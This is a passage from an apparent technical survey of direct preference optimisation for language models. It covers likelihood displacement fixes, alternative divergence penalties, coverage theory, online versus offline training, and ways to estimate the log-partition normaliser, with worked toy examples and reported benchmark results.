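For the toy policy in which the probability of C fell to 0.04, a penalty with λ = 1 raises the loss from 0.095 to 0.405. But cutting the probability of A from 0.01 to 0.002 brings the loss back to 0.095 without restoring C's probability. Cho and colleagues raise the general objection that, for any fixed probability of the preferred response above zero, pushing the probability of the rejected one to zero still minimises the loss.

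An added supervised loss is harder to evade. It adds −α log π_θ(y_w|x), so the weight on raising the preferred response becomes βw + α, while the weight on lowering the rejected one stays at βw. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the supervised weight is at least ten times DPO's weight on the preferred response. It also stays constant as DPO's weight shrinks, so it can move the policy far from the reference. Cho and colleagues plotted the loss for a pair with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. At α = 0.1 it behaved like ordinary DPO, at α = 1 it favoured the intended direction, and at α = 10 it favoured policies far from the reference.

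Their own method, bounded DPO, replaces π_θ(y_l|x) in the loss with a mixture, λπ_θ(y_l|x) + (1−λ)π_ref(y_l|x). Pushing the rejected response's probability to zero then lowers the loss by only a limited amount. For a single pair, as long as the loss never rises, the preferred response keeps at least 1−λ times its reference probability. In the toy case with λ = 0.5, C's probability could not fall below 0.1. However, the loss for that pair is lowest when the preferred response has a probability of 1, whatever the value of β, so the method prevents displacement but does not restore the balance that the KL penalty should provide.

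Yan and colleagues instead use a smaller β for the rejected response than for the preferred one. They trained a model to write poems, with β set to 0.1 for the preferred response. Lowering β for the rejected response below about 0.08 did not consistently improve the results.

Cal-DPO (Xiao et al., 2024) sets a separate target for each response. It adds two squared terms to the loss, which pull the preferred response's log-ratio towards 1/(2β) and the rejected one's towards −1/(2β). With β = 1, the squared terms alone would give C a probability of 0.33 and A 0.30. Unlike IPO, Cal-DPO therefore distinguishes between the two trained policies in the toy table. But its targets are the same for every pair, however close the two responses are in quality.

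Fisch and colleagues train the policy to match the reward gaps of a separate reward model, so the target can vary. This keeps the gaps finite, but it determines the probability of each response only if the data cover all possible responses. They also propose adding KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which has the two policies in the opposite order from the usual penalty and becomes infinite if the trained policy gives zero probability to any response that the reference policy can produce. On a dataset of helpful conversations, a policy trained with this extra penalty to match an ensemble of reward models beat the fine-tuned starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. The advantage was clearer on summaries when the researchers deliberately skewed the training labels towards shorter ones.

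### Filtering out similar pairs

Removing the pairs that cause displacement can prevent it without changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, which they adjusted for length so that the filter would not favour pairs in which the preferred response is the longer one. Refusal rates then rose instead of falling. Adding a supervised loss on the full dataset also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept.

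Most of the pairs that the filter removed contained either two refusals or two compliant answers. Training on either kind alone lowered refusal rates, so developers would have to remove both. Discarding at least 85% of the data is acceptable when the only goal is refusal. It would do more harm in general training, where developers may want to teach small differences between two good answers.

### Replacing the KL divergence

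Pipano and colleagues look for a penalty that doesn't favour displacement in the first place. They replace the KL divergence with

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(t), where t = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence. For other functions, the DPO loss keeps its form, with f′(t) replacing the log-ratio. If f is smooth and f′ has a limit at zero, the derivation works if and only if f′(t) tends to minus infinity as t approaches zero. This condition guarantees that the optimal policy gives every response a nonzero probability. Earlier work also required f to be convex, but this is unnecessary.

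A second condition, needed to avoid displacement, is that f has its minimum at t = 1 or above. Pipano and colleagues call such functions displacement-resistant. They prove that the condition is necessary but not that it is sufficient. The same loss also follows from a flawed objective that applies the penalty only to the responses in the dataset. For KL, the function t log t is negative between 0 and 1 and lowest at t = 1/e, about 0.37, so the flawed objective gives a bonus for making the training responses less likely. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, every training response ends up with at most 37% of its reference probability. Chi-squared preference optimisation, another variant, does not meet the condition either, because its minimum is at about 0.57.

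Their method, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = ½(log t)², which has its minimum at t = 1. The derivative is (log t)/t, so each response has an effective β of β/t, which doubles when the response's probability halves. In the Reddit experiment, 4.21% of the preferred summaries whose probability fell in the first epoch kept falling in all of the next three, compared with 99.63% under DPO. Preferred summaries still became less likely on average, but by much less than under DPO.

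After four epochs, GPT-4 preferred SquaredPO's summaries to the original model's 51.0% of the time, while DPO's rate had dropped to 34.7%. SquaredPO thus avoided this decline but barely improved on the original model. A possible reason is that the function (log t)/t in its formula peaks at t = e, so the loss begins to lower a preferred response's probability once the response is about 2.7 times as likely as under the reference policy. For a summary of 100 tokens, that limit allows each token to become only about 1% more likely.

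## Training on a fixed set of responses

The KL-regularised objective averages over responses sampled from the current policy, so if training makes a response more common, its reward and penalty both count for more. DPO averages over a stored dataset, so a response missing from the dataset never enters the loss, however often the policy comes to produce it. Training is offline if it uses only stored responses, and online if it also samples new ones from the policy as the policy changes.

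The two averages can favour very different policies. In the original toy case, comparing the brush-off (A) with the good explanation (C) does not constrain the probability of the half explanation (B), as the discussion of likelihood displacement showed. With β = 1 and unlimited labels, a policy that returns B 99% of the time can therefore minimise the DPO loss, yet its objective value is −0.14, compared with 0.7 for the reference policy. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version. Any policy that minimises the DPO loss still does so if we scale down the probabilities of all stored responses to a prompt by the same factor and distribute the freed probability among the other responses in any way.

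### Global and partial coverage

Coverage compares a policy with the distribution that produced the data. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, assume that the reference policy wrote the stored responses. Global coverage then means that some constant C satisfies

π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C

for every policy, prompt and response. Partial coverage requires such a bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

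In the toy case C is 5, because a policy that always returns the good explanation raises that explanation's probability from 0.2 to 1. For a 100-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5, C is at least 10³⁰. A language model gives almost every response some probability, so global coverage usually holds technically, but with a constant too large to be useful.

C matters because it multiplies the error. Song and colleagues prove that if the implicit reward has a mean squared error of ε on the reference policy's responses, DPO falls short of the optimal objective by at most about C√ε. For RLHF, a similar bound holds with the smaller constant from partial coverage. Neither bound is useful if the network cannot make ε small, as in the earlier one-parameter example, where C was only 3 and DPO still lowered the expected reward.

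### A minimal loss with an infinite divergence

Without global coverage, DPO has no such guarantee. Song and colleagues consider three responses, of which the reference policy can produce only the first two. The optimal policy divides all its probability between those two. If another policy's implicit reward is too low by the same small amount s on both, the difference between the two rewards is still correct, so the DPO loss is at its minimum. But this policy gives each of the two responses e^(−s/β) times its optimal probability, and gives the remaining 1 − e^(−s/β) to the third. With s = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the third response gets 9.5%. Since the reference policy never produces that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity.

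RLHF avoids this outcome if its reward model's scores stay between −R and R, which developers commonly ensure by clipping or normalising them. The trained policy does at least as well on the objective as the reference policy, whose KL penalty is zero. The trained policy's penalty therefore cannot exceed the largest possible gain in reward, 2R, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β.

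This comparison restricts RLHF's rewards and leaves DPO's implicit rewards free. Song and colleagues acknowledge that DPO would have the same guarantee if developers first discarded every policy beyond the same KL limit. That is impossible for a large network, so they approximate it with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which minimises

L_DPO(θ) + λ KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

HyPO computes the first term from stored pairs and the second from fresh responses sampled from the current policy. The fresh responses need no labels, so HyPO works without a reward model, but it loses DPO's advantage of not sampling during training.

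On summaries of Reddit posts, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO, as judged by GPT-4. HyPO also had a lower KL divergence, as intended (49, compared with 69 for DPO), but its win rate was still below published results for PPO. When only the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct were trained for chat, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7% for HyPO and 28.4% for DPO.

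### Why the KL penalty can be too weak

A limit on the KL divergence still permits extreme policies. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit for RLHF is 20. A policy can stay within this limit while giving 10% probability to a response that has a probability of about e^(−200) under the reference policy. No dataset would contain such a response, so the learned reward for it is a guess. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that this weakness allows over-optimisation, in which a policy exploits errors in the learned reward and its real quality falls.

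They look for a penalty that tracks how unreliable the learned reward is. Write t for π/π_ref, as before, and e(y) for the error in the reward of response y. An average over π equals an average over π_ref weighted by t, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π|e| = E_ref[t|e|] ≤ √(E_ref[t²]) · √(E_ref[e²]).

The last factor is the error on the reference policy's responses, which the data can make small. The factor before it is the square root of E_π[t], a coverage coefficient for the single policy π. Apart from constants, this coefficient equals the chi-squared divergence of π from the reference policy. In the toy case it is 1.75 for the optimal policy and 5 for the policy that always returns C.

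Huang and colleagues therefore add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. The sum is one of the penalties that Pipano and colleagues studied, with f(t) = ½(t − 1)² + t log t, so t + log t replaces the log-ratio in DPO:

L_χPO = −E[log σ(β(t_w + log t_w) − β(t_l + log t_l))].

This is chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO). The full method also clips the difference inside σ. The KL part is needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce some probabilities to zero, which breaks the derivation.

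For large t, the new term penalises further increases much more heavily. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a KL-regularised optimum can multiply a response's probability by up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The combined penalty lowers that limit to around 11. It also restricts increases when the reward is correct. In the toy case with β = 1, the combined penalty gives (0.326, 0.335, 0.339) instead of (0.179, 0.292, 0.529).

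Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of χPO over DPO with an example of four responses. One is safe, with a reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of 0.5, and another has a reward of 0. The other two are rare, with a reference probability of 0.05 each in one version of the example, and by chance neither appears in the data. One of these has a true reward of 1 and the other a true reward of 0, but the learned reward swaps them. With β = 0.1, DPO gives 94% of its probability to the rare response whose true reward is 0, and the expected true reward falls from 0.30 under the reference policy to 0.03. With the same learned reward, χPO gives that response 26% and reaches an expected true reward of 0.36.

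With a better choice of β, DPO would do nearly as well as χPO in this example. At β = 0.5 its expected reward is 0.33, compared with 0.37 for χPO at its best setting. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that sometimes no β is adequate.

### What the chi-squared guarantee requires

With a suitable β, Huang and colleagues prove that χPO falls short of any comparison policy π by at most about

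V e^(2R) √(C^π log(N/δ)/n).

Here C^π is the coverage coefficient E_π[t], n is the number of comparisons, N is the number of policies that the network can represent, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The data need to cover only the policy in the comparison, whereas guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that the network could represent. This protects against learning a policy much worse than the reference, but it doesn't ensure the best policy overall if the data cover that policy poorly.

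The proof assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards between 0 and R, that the reference policy generated the pairs, and that the network can represent the optimum under the combined penalty. It also assumes that differences in implicit reward are at most V. The factor e^(2R) is already about 22,000 at R = 5. The best β depends on quantities the developer does not know. If preferences are cyclic, Huang and colleagues prove that no offline method can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the target policy.

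Another approach is to choose a pessimistic reward among those that fit the data. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) penalises rewards under which some policy would score much higher than a baseline. Substituting the closed-form policy turns this penalty into a supervised loss on the baseline's responses. Chen and colleagues prove error bounds for policies derived from a set of reward functions. Huang and colleagues prove that, for more general policy classes, DPO with a supervised loss can still over-optimise unless the class satisfies a convexity condition that language models do not meet.

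### Measured over-optimisation

Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline. The table gives the win rates.

| β | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
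| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

DPO and χPO perform about equally at the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass. DPO's quality peaked roughly halfway through the first pass and then declined. Pipano and colleagues saw a similar decline over four passes with a larger model. Repeated passes can also cause ordinary overfitting, so the effect of β is better evidence for over-optimisation. With a single pass, cutting β to a tenth reduced DPO's win rate from 55.8% to 14.7%. χPO's win rate also fell after four passes at β = 0.05, so its penalty reduces the problem but does not remove it.

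### The same optimiser with different data

Many comparisons have found that online training beats offline training, but they often compare PPO with DPO and so change the optimiser along with the data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) used DPO for both, training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The offline runs used stored human comparisons. For the online runs, the researchers trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned model, and sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy. The reward model ranked these, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. The hyperparameters were the same for the online and offline runs.

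Online DPO consistently beat offline DPO, even with the same number of training steps. A policy already trained with offline DPO improved more from a round of online DPO than from a second pass over the stored data. Online DPO's lead in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as the team trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons.

The result is puzzling because the online runs had no additional human labels. All the reward model's information about human preferences came from the stored comparisons, and sampling from the policy cannot add to it. Swamy and colleagues prove that online and offline training find the same policy, whatever the coverage, if the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards, the policy class contains the optimum, and both optimisations are exact. Any real advantage of online training therefore has to come from a failure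 of at least one of these conditions.

### Coverage or easier judging

Swamy and colleagues accept that poor coverage contributes, but they give several reasons to think it isn't the whole explanation. HyPO adds a KL penalty on fresh samples but still performs worse than fully online methods. SimPO does well on several benchmarks without a reference policy. Their own online and offline runs used the same form of regularisation.

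These points are stronger evidence against poor regularisation than against poor coverage. HyPO's fresh samples have no labels, so they can restrain the policy but can't show which of its new responses are good. Online DPO gets labels for the policy's new responses and trains on them with a loss of the same form as offline DPO's.

Swamy and colleagues prefer the hypothesis that judging a response is easier than generating one. From relatively few comparisons, a reward model can learn a simple rule for recognising a good summary, while a policy must learn which word to choose at every step. Online training first finds a simple reward and then searches for a policy that is optimal for it, whereas offline training searches among all policies, including many that are optimal only for complicated rewards.

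Some of their measurements fit this account. Reward models much smaller than the policy were nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries, and much larger ones were no improvement. Reward models that score a whole response also predicted held-out preferences better than models that add up token scores, as DPO does. To test the rival explanation that extra samples merely make optimisation easier, the team nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training, but the win rate barely changed.

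The hypothesis predicts that the online advantage disappears when judging is no easier than generating. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, and online DPO improved the offline policy's win rate by about one percentage point at most. But a dataset can cover two-word responses far more easily than full summaries, so the coverage explanation makes the same prediction.

Their other test used ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. A reward model could apply this measure only if it could reproduce the human summary for each prompt, and a policy that could do the same could output that summary as its answer. Online DPO did not improve results on this test. This is harder to explain by coverage, but a reward model without access to the human summary may also give poor labels, which would remove the benefit of online training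 for a different reason.

In the earlier experiment on Hamiltonian cycles, a policy's implicit reward identified correct routes almost perfectly, although the policy could not generate any. This limits the hypothesis, because it shows that learning to judge through a policy's probabilities does not always require learning to generate. The extra difficulty probably depends on the task. Coverage and easier judging can also work together, since a reward model that generalises well can label new responses that the stored data lack.

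### Which stored responses matter

If developers must use a fixed dataset, they can still choose what goes into it. When winning and losing responses come independently from distributions p₊ and p₋, the fitted score is log(p₊/p₋), as Pukdee and colleagues found. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that the policy that minimises the DPO loss is then proportional to

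π_ref(y|x) [p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)]^(1/β).

With β = 1 and rejected responses drawn from the reference policy, this is p₊, so training can at best reproduce the preferred responses. Pan and colleagues tested how much each response in a pair matters by ranking five responses per prompt with a reward model and training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairings. On UltraFeedback prompts, with the worst response always rejected, changing the preferred response from the second-worst to the best raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8% to 36.5%. Changing the rejected response while keeping the best one as preferred moved the score only between 33.6% and 36.5%.

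The source of rejected responses may matter more than their quality. In one experiment, replacing a tenth of the data with pairs whose rejected responses came from the model itself raised the score from 34.5% to 39.4%. The same change added only 1.9 points when the preferred responses were poor. These results fit a coverage explanation, in which the model learns which of its own likely answers to avoid but also needs good alternatives to learn from.

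Pan et al. and Kim et al. both state that a DPO step cannot change the probability of a response that is not in the data. That result does not account for the effect of parameters shared across responses. In Kim et al.'s experiment, training on one pair also raised the probability of a response similar to the preferred one.

With such generalisation, DPO can even find the best response when the data omit it. Song and colleagues consider three responses that start out equally likely, with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and a policy with one adjustable weight per feature. Suppose the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, β = 1, and the data compare only the second response with the third. DPO then raises the first feature's weight by 1 and lowers the second's by 1. The probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, which is the optimal policy. The second response, though preferred in the data, correctly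 becomes less likely as the first gains probability. DPO can learn this from one comparison because the two compared responses differ in the same feature direction along which reward varies.

### New comparisons in every round

Online DPO addresses coverage directly. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, a person or another model labels them, and the DPO loss updates the policy. Versions with a few large rounds are usually called iterative DPO. Within a round, the samples still become outdated as the policy changes, as also happens in reinforcement learning.

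Both responses in a pair should normally be sampled from the current policy. Pan and colleagues analyse a version in which only the rejected responses are, while the preferred ones are fixed. At small β, every pair has a weight of about one half. Because the weights are nearly equal and the average of ∇ log π over a policy's own responses is zero, lowering the probability of the rejected responses has almost no net effect. The method is then mostly supervised training on the preferred responses. In their UltraFeedback test, this version scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for supervised training on the same preferred responses.

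*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, from January 2026, explains why repeated rounds can help so much. It studies policies that adjust one weight per feature and measures coverage by how much the features vary in the sampled responses, compared with how much they vary under the optimal policy. Let r_k be the distance between the current weights and the optimal ones after k rounds, and C(r) the worst coverage coefficient of any policy within distance r of the optimum. With n comparisons per round, the distance after the next round satisfies roughly

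r_(k+1)² ≤ constant × C(r_k)/n.

A smaller distance means better coverage, so the next batch is more informative and the distance shrinks again. The theorem guarantees this only if the batch size n exceeds a multiple of C(R), where R is the largest possible initial distance and C(R) can grow exponentially with R. With smaller batches, the first update may not improve coverage. Online sampling therefore still needs extra data when the starting policy is poor, but far less than training on a fixed set does.

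An offline method needs on the order of C(R)/ε² comparisons in the worst case to reach a distance of ε. The online method needs about R²/ε² or C(R) log(R/ε), whichever is larger. With C(R) = 1,000, R = 4 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the offline method needs 10 million comparisons and the online method needs 160,000. The result assumes that the policy class contains the optimum, that β is about 1/R and that labels follow the true Bradley-Terry probabilities. With an AI judge, the policy would converge to the judge's preferences instead.

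The paper also tested repeated rounds of online DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct, with a reward model supplying the labels. The length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 32.0% before training to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three rounds. Three passes over off-policy data gave 41.3%. On Reddit summaries, online DPO kept improving over five rounds, while offline DPO got worse after its first pass.

Developers must also choose a reference policy for later rounds. If each round penalises departures only from the previous policy, the reward's effects accumulate. After K exact rounds, the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(Kr/β), which is the optimum for a penalty K times weaker. In the toy case with β = 1, five rounds would raise the probability of C to 99%. Keeping the original reference policy avoids this. The paper found a small sign of the problem in REBEL, a method that fits reward differences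 by least squares and resets its reference each round. Its score peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, while a version that corrected for the earlier rounds reached 44.1%.

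## Estimating the normaliser when it does not cancel

DPO avoids estimating the normaliser Z(x) by comparing two responses to the same prompt, because log Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. But much feedback concerns a single response, such as a thumbs-up from a user or a reward of 1 or 0 from a program that checks solutions to maths problems. There is then no second reward to subtract, so log Z(x) stays in the equation.

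The logarithm of the closed-form policy gives

log[π*(y|x)/π_old(y|x)] = r(x,y)/β − log Z(x).

Here π_old is the policy from which the KL penalty measures departures. It can be the original reference policy or, when training proceeds in rounds, the policy at the start of the current round. Several methods treat the right-hand side as a target and fit the policy to it by least squares:

L(θ) = ½ E[( log[π_θ(y|x)/π_old(y|x)] − r(x,y)/β + log Z(x) )²].

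If Z(x) were known, this loss would set a target for the probability of each response, whereas DPO sets a target only for the gap between two responses. In the toy case with β = 1, the targets are −1.027 for the brush-off (A), −0.027 for the half explanation (B) and 0.973 for the good explanation (C). Two of the trained policies in the discussion of likelihood displacement had the same DPO loss, although one raised the probability of C to 0.40 and the other cut it to 0.04. The squared errors on A and C add up to 0.42 for the first policy and 15.0 for the second, so the regression loss distinguishes them.

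Nobody can compute Z(x) exactly for a real model, so each method replaces β log Z(x) with a number, written V(x) below. V(x) has the same units as the reward, and the training program subtracts it from r(x,y).

### When an error matters

An error in V(x) shifts the targets of all responses to a prompt by the same amount. Its effect on the gradient is proportional to the average of ∇ log π_θ(y|x) over the training responses. If those responses are sampled from the current policy, this average is zero in expectation, because probabilities sum to one. V is then only a baseline, which affects how noisy the updates are but not their average direction.

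Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, point out that this no longer holds when the responses come from a stored dataset or an older policy. The average is then generally not zero, and a wrong V changes the policy that training produces. Most reinforcement learning on language models is at least slightly off-policy, because generating text is slow, so developers make several updates from each batch of responses.

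### One constant for a whole batch

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train on responses that carry only a label of desirable or undesirable. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. With s for the log-ratio log(π_θ/π_ref) and the default weights, the loss is

1 − σ(β(s − z₀)) for a desirable response, and 1 − σ(β(z₀ − s)) for an undesirable one.

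The reference point z₀ is KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), the average of s over the policy's own responses. If z₀ were computed separately for each prompt, subtracting it from s would remove the normaliser. At the optimum, both terms contain −log Z(x), so the difference is the response's reward minus the policy's average reward, all divided by β.

Sampling from the policy to compute z₀ is slow, so KTO uses a rough estimate. It pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative result with zero. KTO then uses this estimate as the reference point for every prompt in the batch.

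Using an average value of β log Z across prompts assumes that the value hardly differs between them, which is a poor assumption when some prompts are much harder than others. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, β = 1, and the reference policy solves one problem 10% of the time and another 90% of the time. The correct values of β log Z are 0.159 and 0.935, which average 0.547. In a least-squares regression, using the average for both would raise the targets for all answers to the easy problem, including the wrong ones, and lower them for all answers to the hard problem, including the right ones.

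KTO's own loss is less sensitive to such errors. It always pushes desirable responses up and undesirable ones down, and z₀ affects only how strongly. Even so, the rough estimate helped. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed z₀ while training a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, accuracy fell from 53.5% to 49.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 52.6% to 49.0% on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Scores on two other benchmarks hardly changed.

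### A learned value for each prompt

Direct reward optimisation (DRO), the method of Richemond and colleagues, trains a second network to output V(x) and fits it together with the policy by minimising

½ E[( r(x,y) − V(x) − β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] )²].

The loss does not give the second network the normaliser as a target, but it can reach zero only if the policy equals π_ref exp((r − V)/β) on every response. Since the policy's probabilities sum to one, V must equal β log Z. This argument requires that both networks can represent their targets and that the data could include any response the reference policy can produce.

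If V is wrong and stays fixed, the log-probabilities of the resulting policy π_V differ from the optimal ones by at most

(2/β) · max over y of |(V_fit − V)(1 − π_V/μ)|,

where μ is the policy that wrote the data and V_fit is the value that would fit π_V best. The bound shrinks to zero either when V is right or when the trained policy matches the data. It also grows as β shrinks, so an error that is harmless under a strong penalty can be serious under a weak one.

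The team trained T5 models on UltraFeedback and used the language model PaLM 2 as a judge. DRO's answers beat KTO's 63.4% of the time with the 770-million-parameter model and 57.5% with the 3-billion-parameter model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of estimating the normaliser, because DRO used the numerical rewards while KTO used only whether each reward was above the batch average.

A more informative test compares two versions of DRO. The version with separate values beat the starting model 76.6% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the version with a single value for the whole batch. Sharing one network between the policy and V had a larger effect, reducing the win rate to between 55% and 58% with either kind of value.

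### Several responses to one prompt

If a developer can obtain two scored responses to the same prompt, the normaliser cancels again. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, fit the difference between two log-ratios to the difference between two rewards:

( β[log(π_θ(y|x)/π_old(y|x)) − log(π_θ(y′|x)/π_old(y′|x))] − [r(x,y) − r(x,y′)] )².

Unlike DPO, REBEL uses the size of the reward difference, not just which response was preferred. In each pair, one response comes from the current policy and the other from either the same policy or a fixed dataset. A perfect fit on every pair gives the closed-form optimum, as in DPO's idealised case. REBEL makes no assumption about the normaliser, but it needs more memory because it must process two responses at once.

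With more than two responses, the program can average. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, draw K responses to a prompt and estimate

log Ẑ(x) = (1/K) Σ_j ( r(x,y_j)/β − log[π_θ(y_j|x)/π_ref(y_j|x)] ).

At the optimum, every term in the sum equals log Z(x). Substituting the estimate into the regression turns the loss into the variance of these terms within the group. For K = 2, this is REBEL's squared difference, apart from a constant factor and the choice of reference policy. Like DPO's loss, both losses stay the same when the probabilities of all the sampled responses are multiplied by the same factor.

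Before the policy reaches the optimum, the group average underestimates log Z(x) on average. When the responses come from the current policy, its expected value for that prompt is J(π_θ)/β, which equals log Z(x) − KL(π_θ ‖ π*) by the identity behind the closed form. In the toy case, the estimate is 0.7 before training and rises to 1.027 as the policy approaches π*.

Bartoldson and colleagues value this approach mainly because the ideal solution doesn't depend on which policy wrote the responses, as long as that policy could have written any response. Their system can therefore generate and store text continuously on many processors while a separate processor trains on the stored text, even when that text is slightly out of date. They report that this made training at least four times as fast.

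### Samples from the reference policy

The normaliser is an average over the reference policy, since Z(x) = E_ref[exp(r(x,y)/β)]. A developer can therefore estimate it before training begins. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, do this in a method called A*-PO. They sample eight solutions to each maths problem from the reference policy and compute

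V(x) = β log[ (1/8) Σ_i exp(r(x,y_i)/β) ].

They then run the regression with a single new response per prompt from the current policy.

The estimate is useful only if the reference policy solves the problem reasonably often. At a pass rate of 10%, there is a 43% chance that all eight solutions are wrong, which makes the estimate zero. The team's guarantee therefore requires a minimum pass rate, and the method can optionally discard problems for which every sampled solution is wrong.

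Even with no estimation error, the first stage of A*-PO would give the wrong normaliser for the training objective. Brantley and colleagues compute V with β = 0.5 to make the estimate smoother, but train with β = 0.001 to allow larger changes to the policy. For a problem with a 10% pass rate, the correct V is 0.247 at β = 0.5 and 0.998 at β = 0.001.

The method worked well despite this large error. On the MATH500 benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 76.2% with A*-PO, 74.4% with PPO and 73.2% with GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same prompt. Training took 11 hours with A*-PO and about 20 with each of the other two. The error probably did little harm because A*-PO trains on fresh responses from the current policy, which makes V little more than a baseline.

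### The mean reward

The simplest substitute is the average reward of the sampled responses to a prompt. Moonshot AI used it to train its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses what this version of the regression optimises.

The approximation is good when β is large. In that case exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and β log Z(x) is close to the mean reward. For rewards of 0 and 1 and a pass rate of p, the exact value is

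β log Z = β log[1 + p(e^(1/β) − 1)].

The table shows how the approximation fails for a prompt with a 10% pass rate. The last two columns give the pass rate after one round, assuming unlimited data and a policy that can take any form.

| β | β log Z | Mean reward | New pass rate, exact normaliser | New pass rate, mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.105 | 0.1 | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.1 | 23.2% | 22.0% |
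| 0.1 | 0.770 | 0.1 | 99.96% | 74.6% |

At β = 0.1, the mean reward is too low by 0.670. Dividing by β turns this into an error of 6.7 in every log-ratio, so each response's target probability is about 811 times too high. The regression target for correct answers would make them about 8,100 times as likely, but they already have 10% of the probability, so they can become at most ten times as likely. No policy can meet these targets, so training can only fit them as closely as possible.

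### The hidden penalty

Xu and colleagues work out exactly which policy that is. Write t for the ratio π_new(y|x)/π_old(y|x). Minimising the squared error, subject to the probabilities summing to one, gives

log t + c·t = (r − mean reward)/β,

where c is a number for each prompt that makes the sum come out right. (The paper solves this for t with the Lambert W function, the inverse of w·e^w.) With the exact normaliser, the term c·t would be absent. It grows with t, so it holds back the responses that gain the most. In the example with β = 0.1, c is 0.937. Correct answers become 7.5 times as likely instead of 10 times, and wrong answers keep 28% of their probability instead of 0.05%.

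The same equation describes the policy that maximises

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_old) − (βc/2) χ²(π ‖ π_old),

where χ² is the average of (t − 1)² over responses from π_old. Using the mean reward therefore amounts to adding a chi-squared penalty, which chi-squared preference optimisation adds on purpose to offline training. Here its strength adapts to the prompt. For small β, the coefficient βc is about p(1−p), and moving all the probability to correct answers incurs a penalty of about (1−p)²/2. That is 0.405 at a pass rate of 10% but only 0.005 at 90%. Unlike the KL penalty, it doesn't vanish as β approaches zero.

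With 0/1 rewards, the approximate update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by one factor and every wrong answer by another, so it always matches an exact update with some larger β. When the stated β is 0.1, the effective value is 0.31 for a prompt with a 10% pass rate, 0.18 at 50% and 0.11 at 90%. The approximation therefore strengthens the penalty much more on hard prompts than on easy ones.

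### Why a more faithful estimate can do worse

An alternative is to estimate Z(x) by averaging exp(r/β) over the same sampled responses. With few samples this estimate is very unstable, because it depends almost entirely on whether they include a correct answer.

Suppose we sample 16 responses to the prompt with a 10% pass rate, again with β = 0.1, and estimate the normaliser for each response from the other 15. The correct target for a wrong answer's log-ratio is −7.7. The estimated target is 0 if none of the other 15 is correct, which happens 21% of the time, and −7.3 if exactly one is. With the mean reward, one correct answer moves the target only from 0 to −0.67.

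Xu and colleagues turn this into a bound on the improvement from one round. With exact targets, the partition function gives faster improvement than the mean reward. But its estimation error is large until the number of samples per prompt exceeds roughly 1/p, and the bound also multiplies errors by a larger factor for this method. The mean reward does better when both the pass rate and the number of samples are small, but the partition function can do better when there are many samples. The analysis assumes 0/1 rewards, a small β and a policy class that contains the ideal update.

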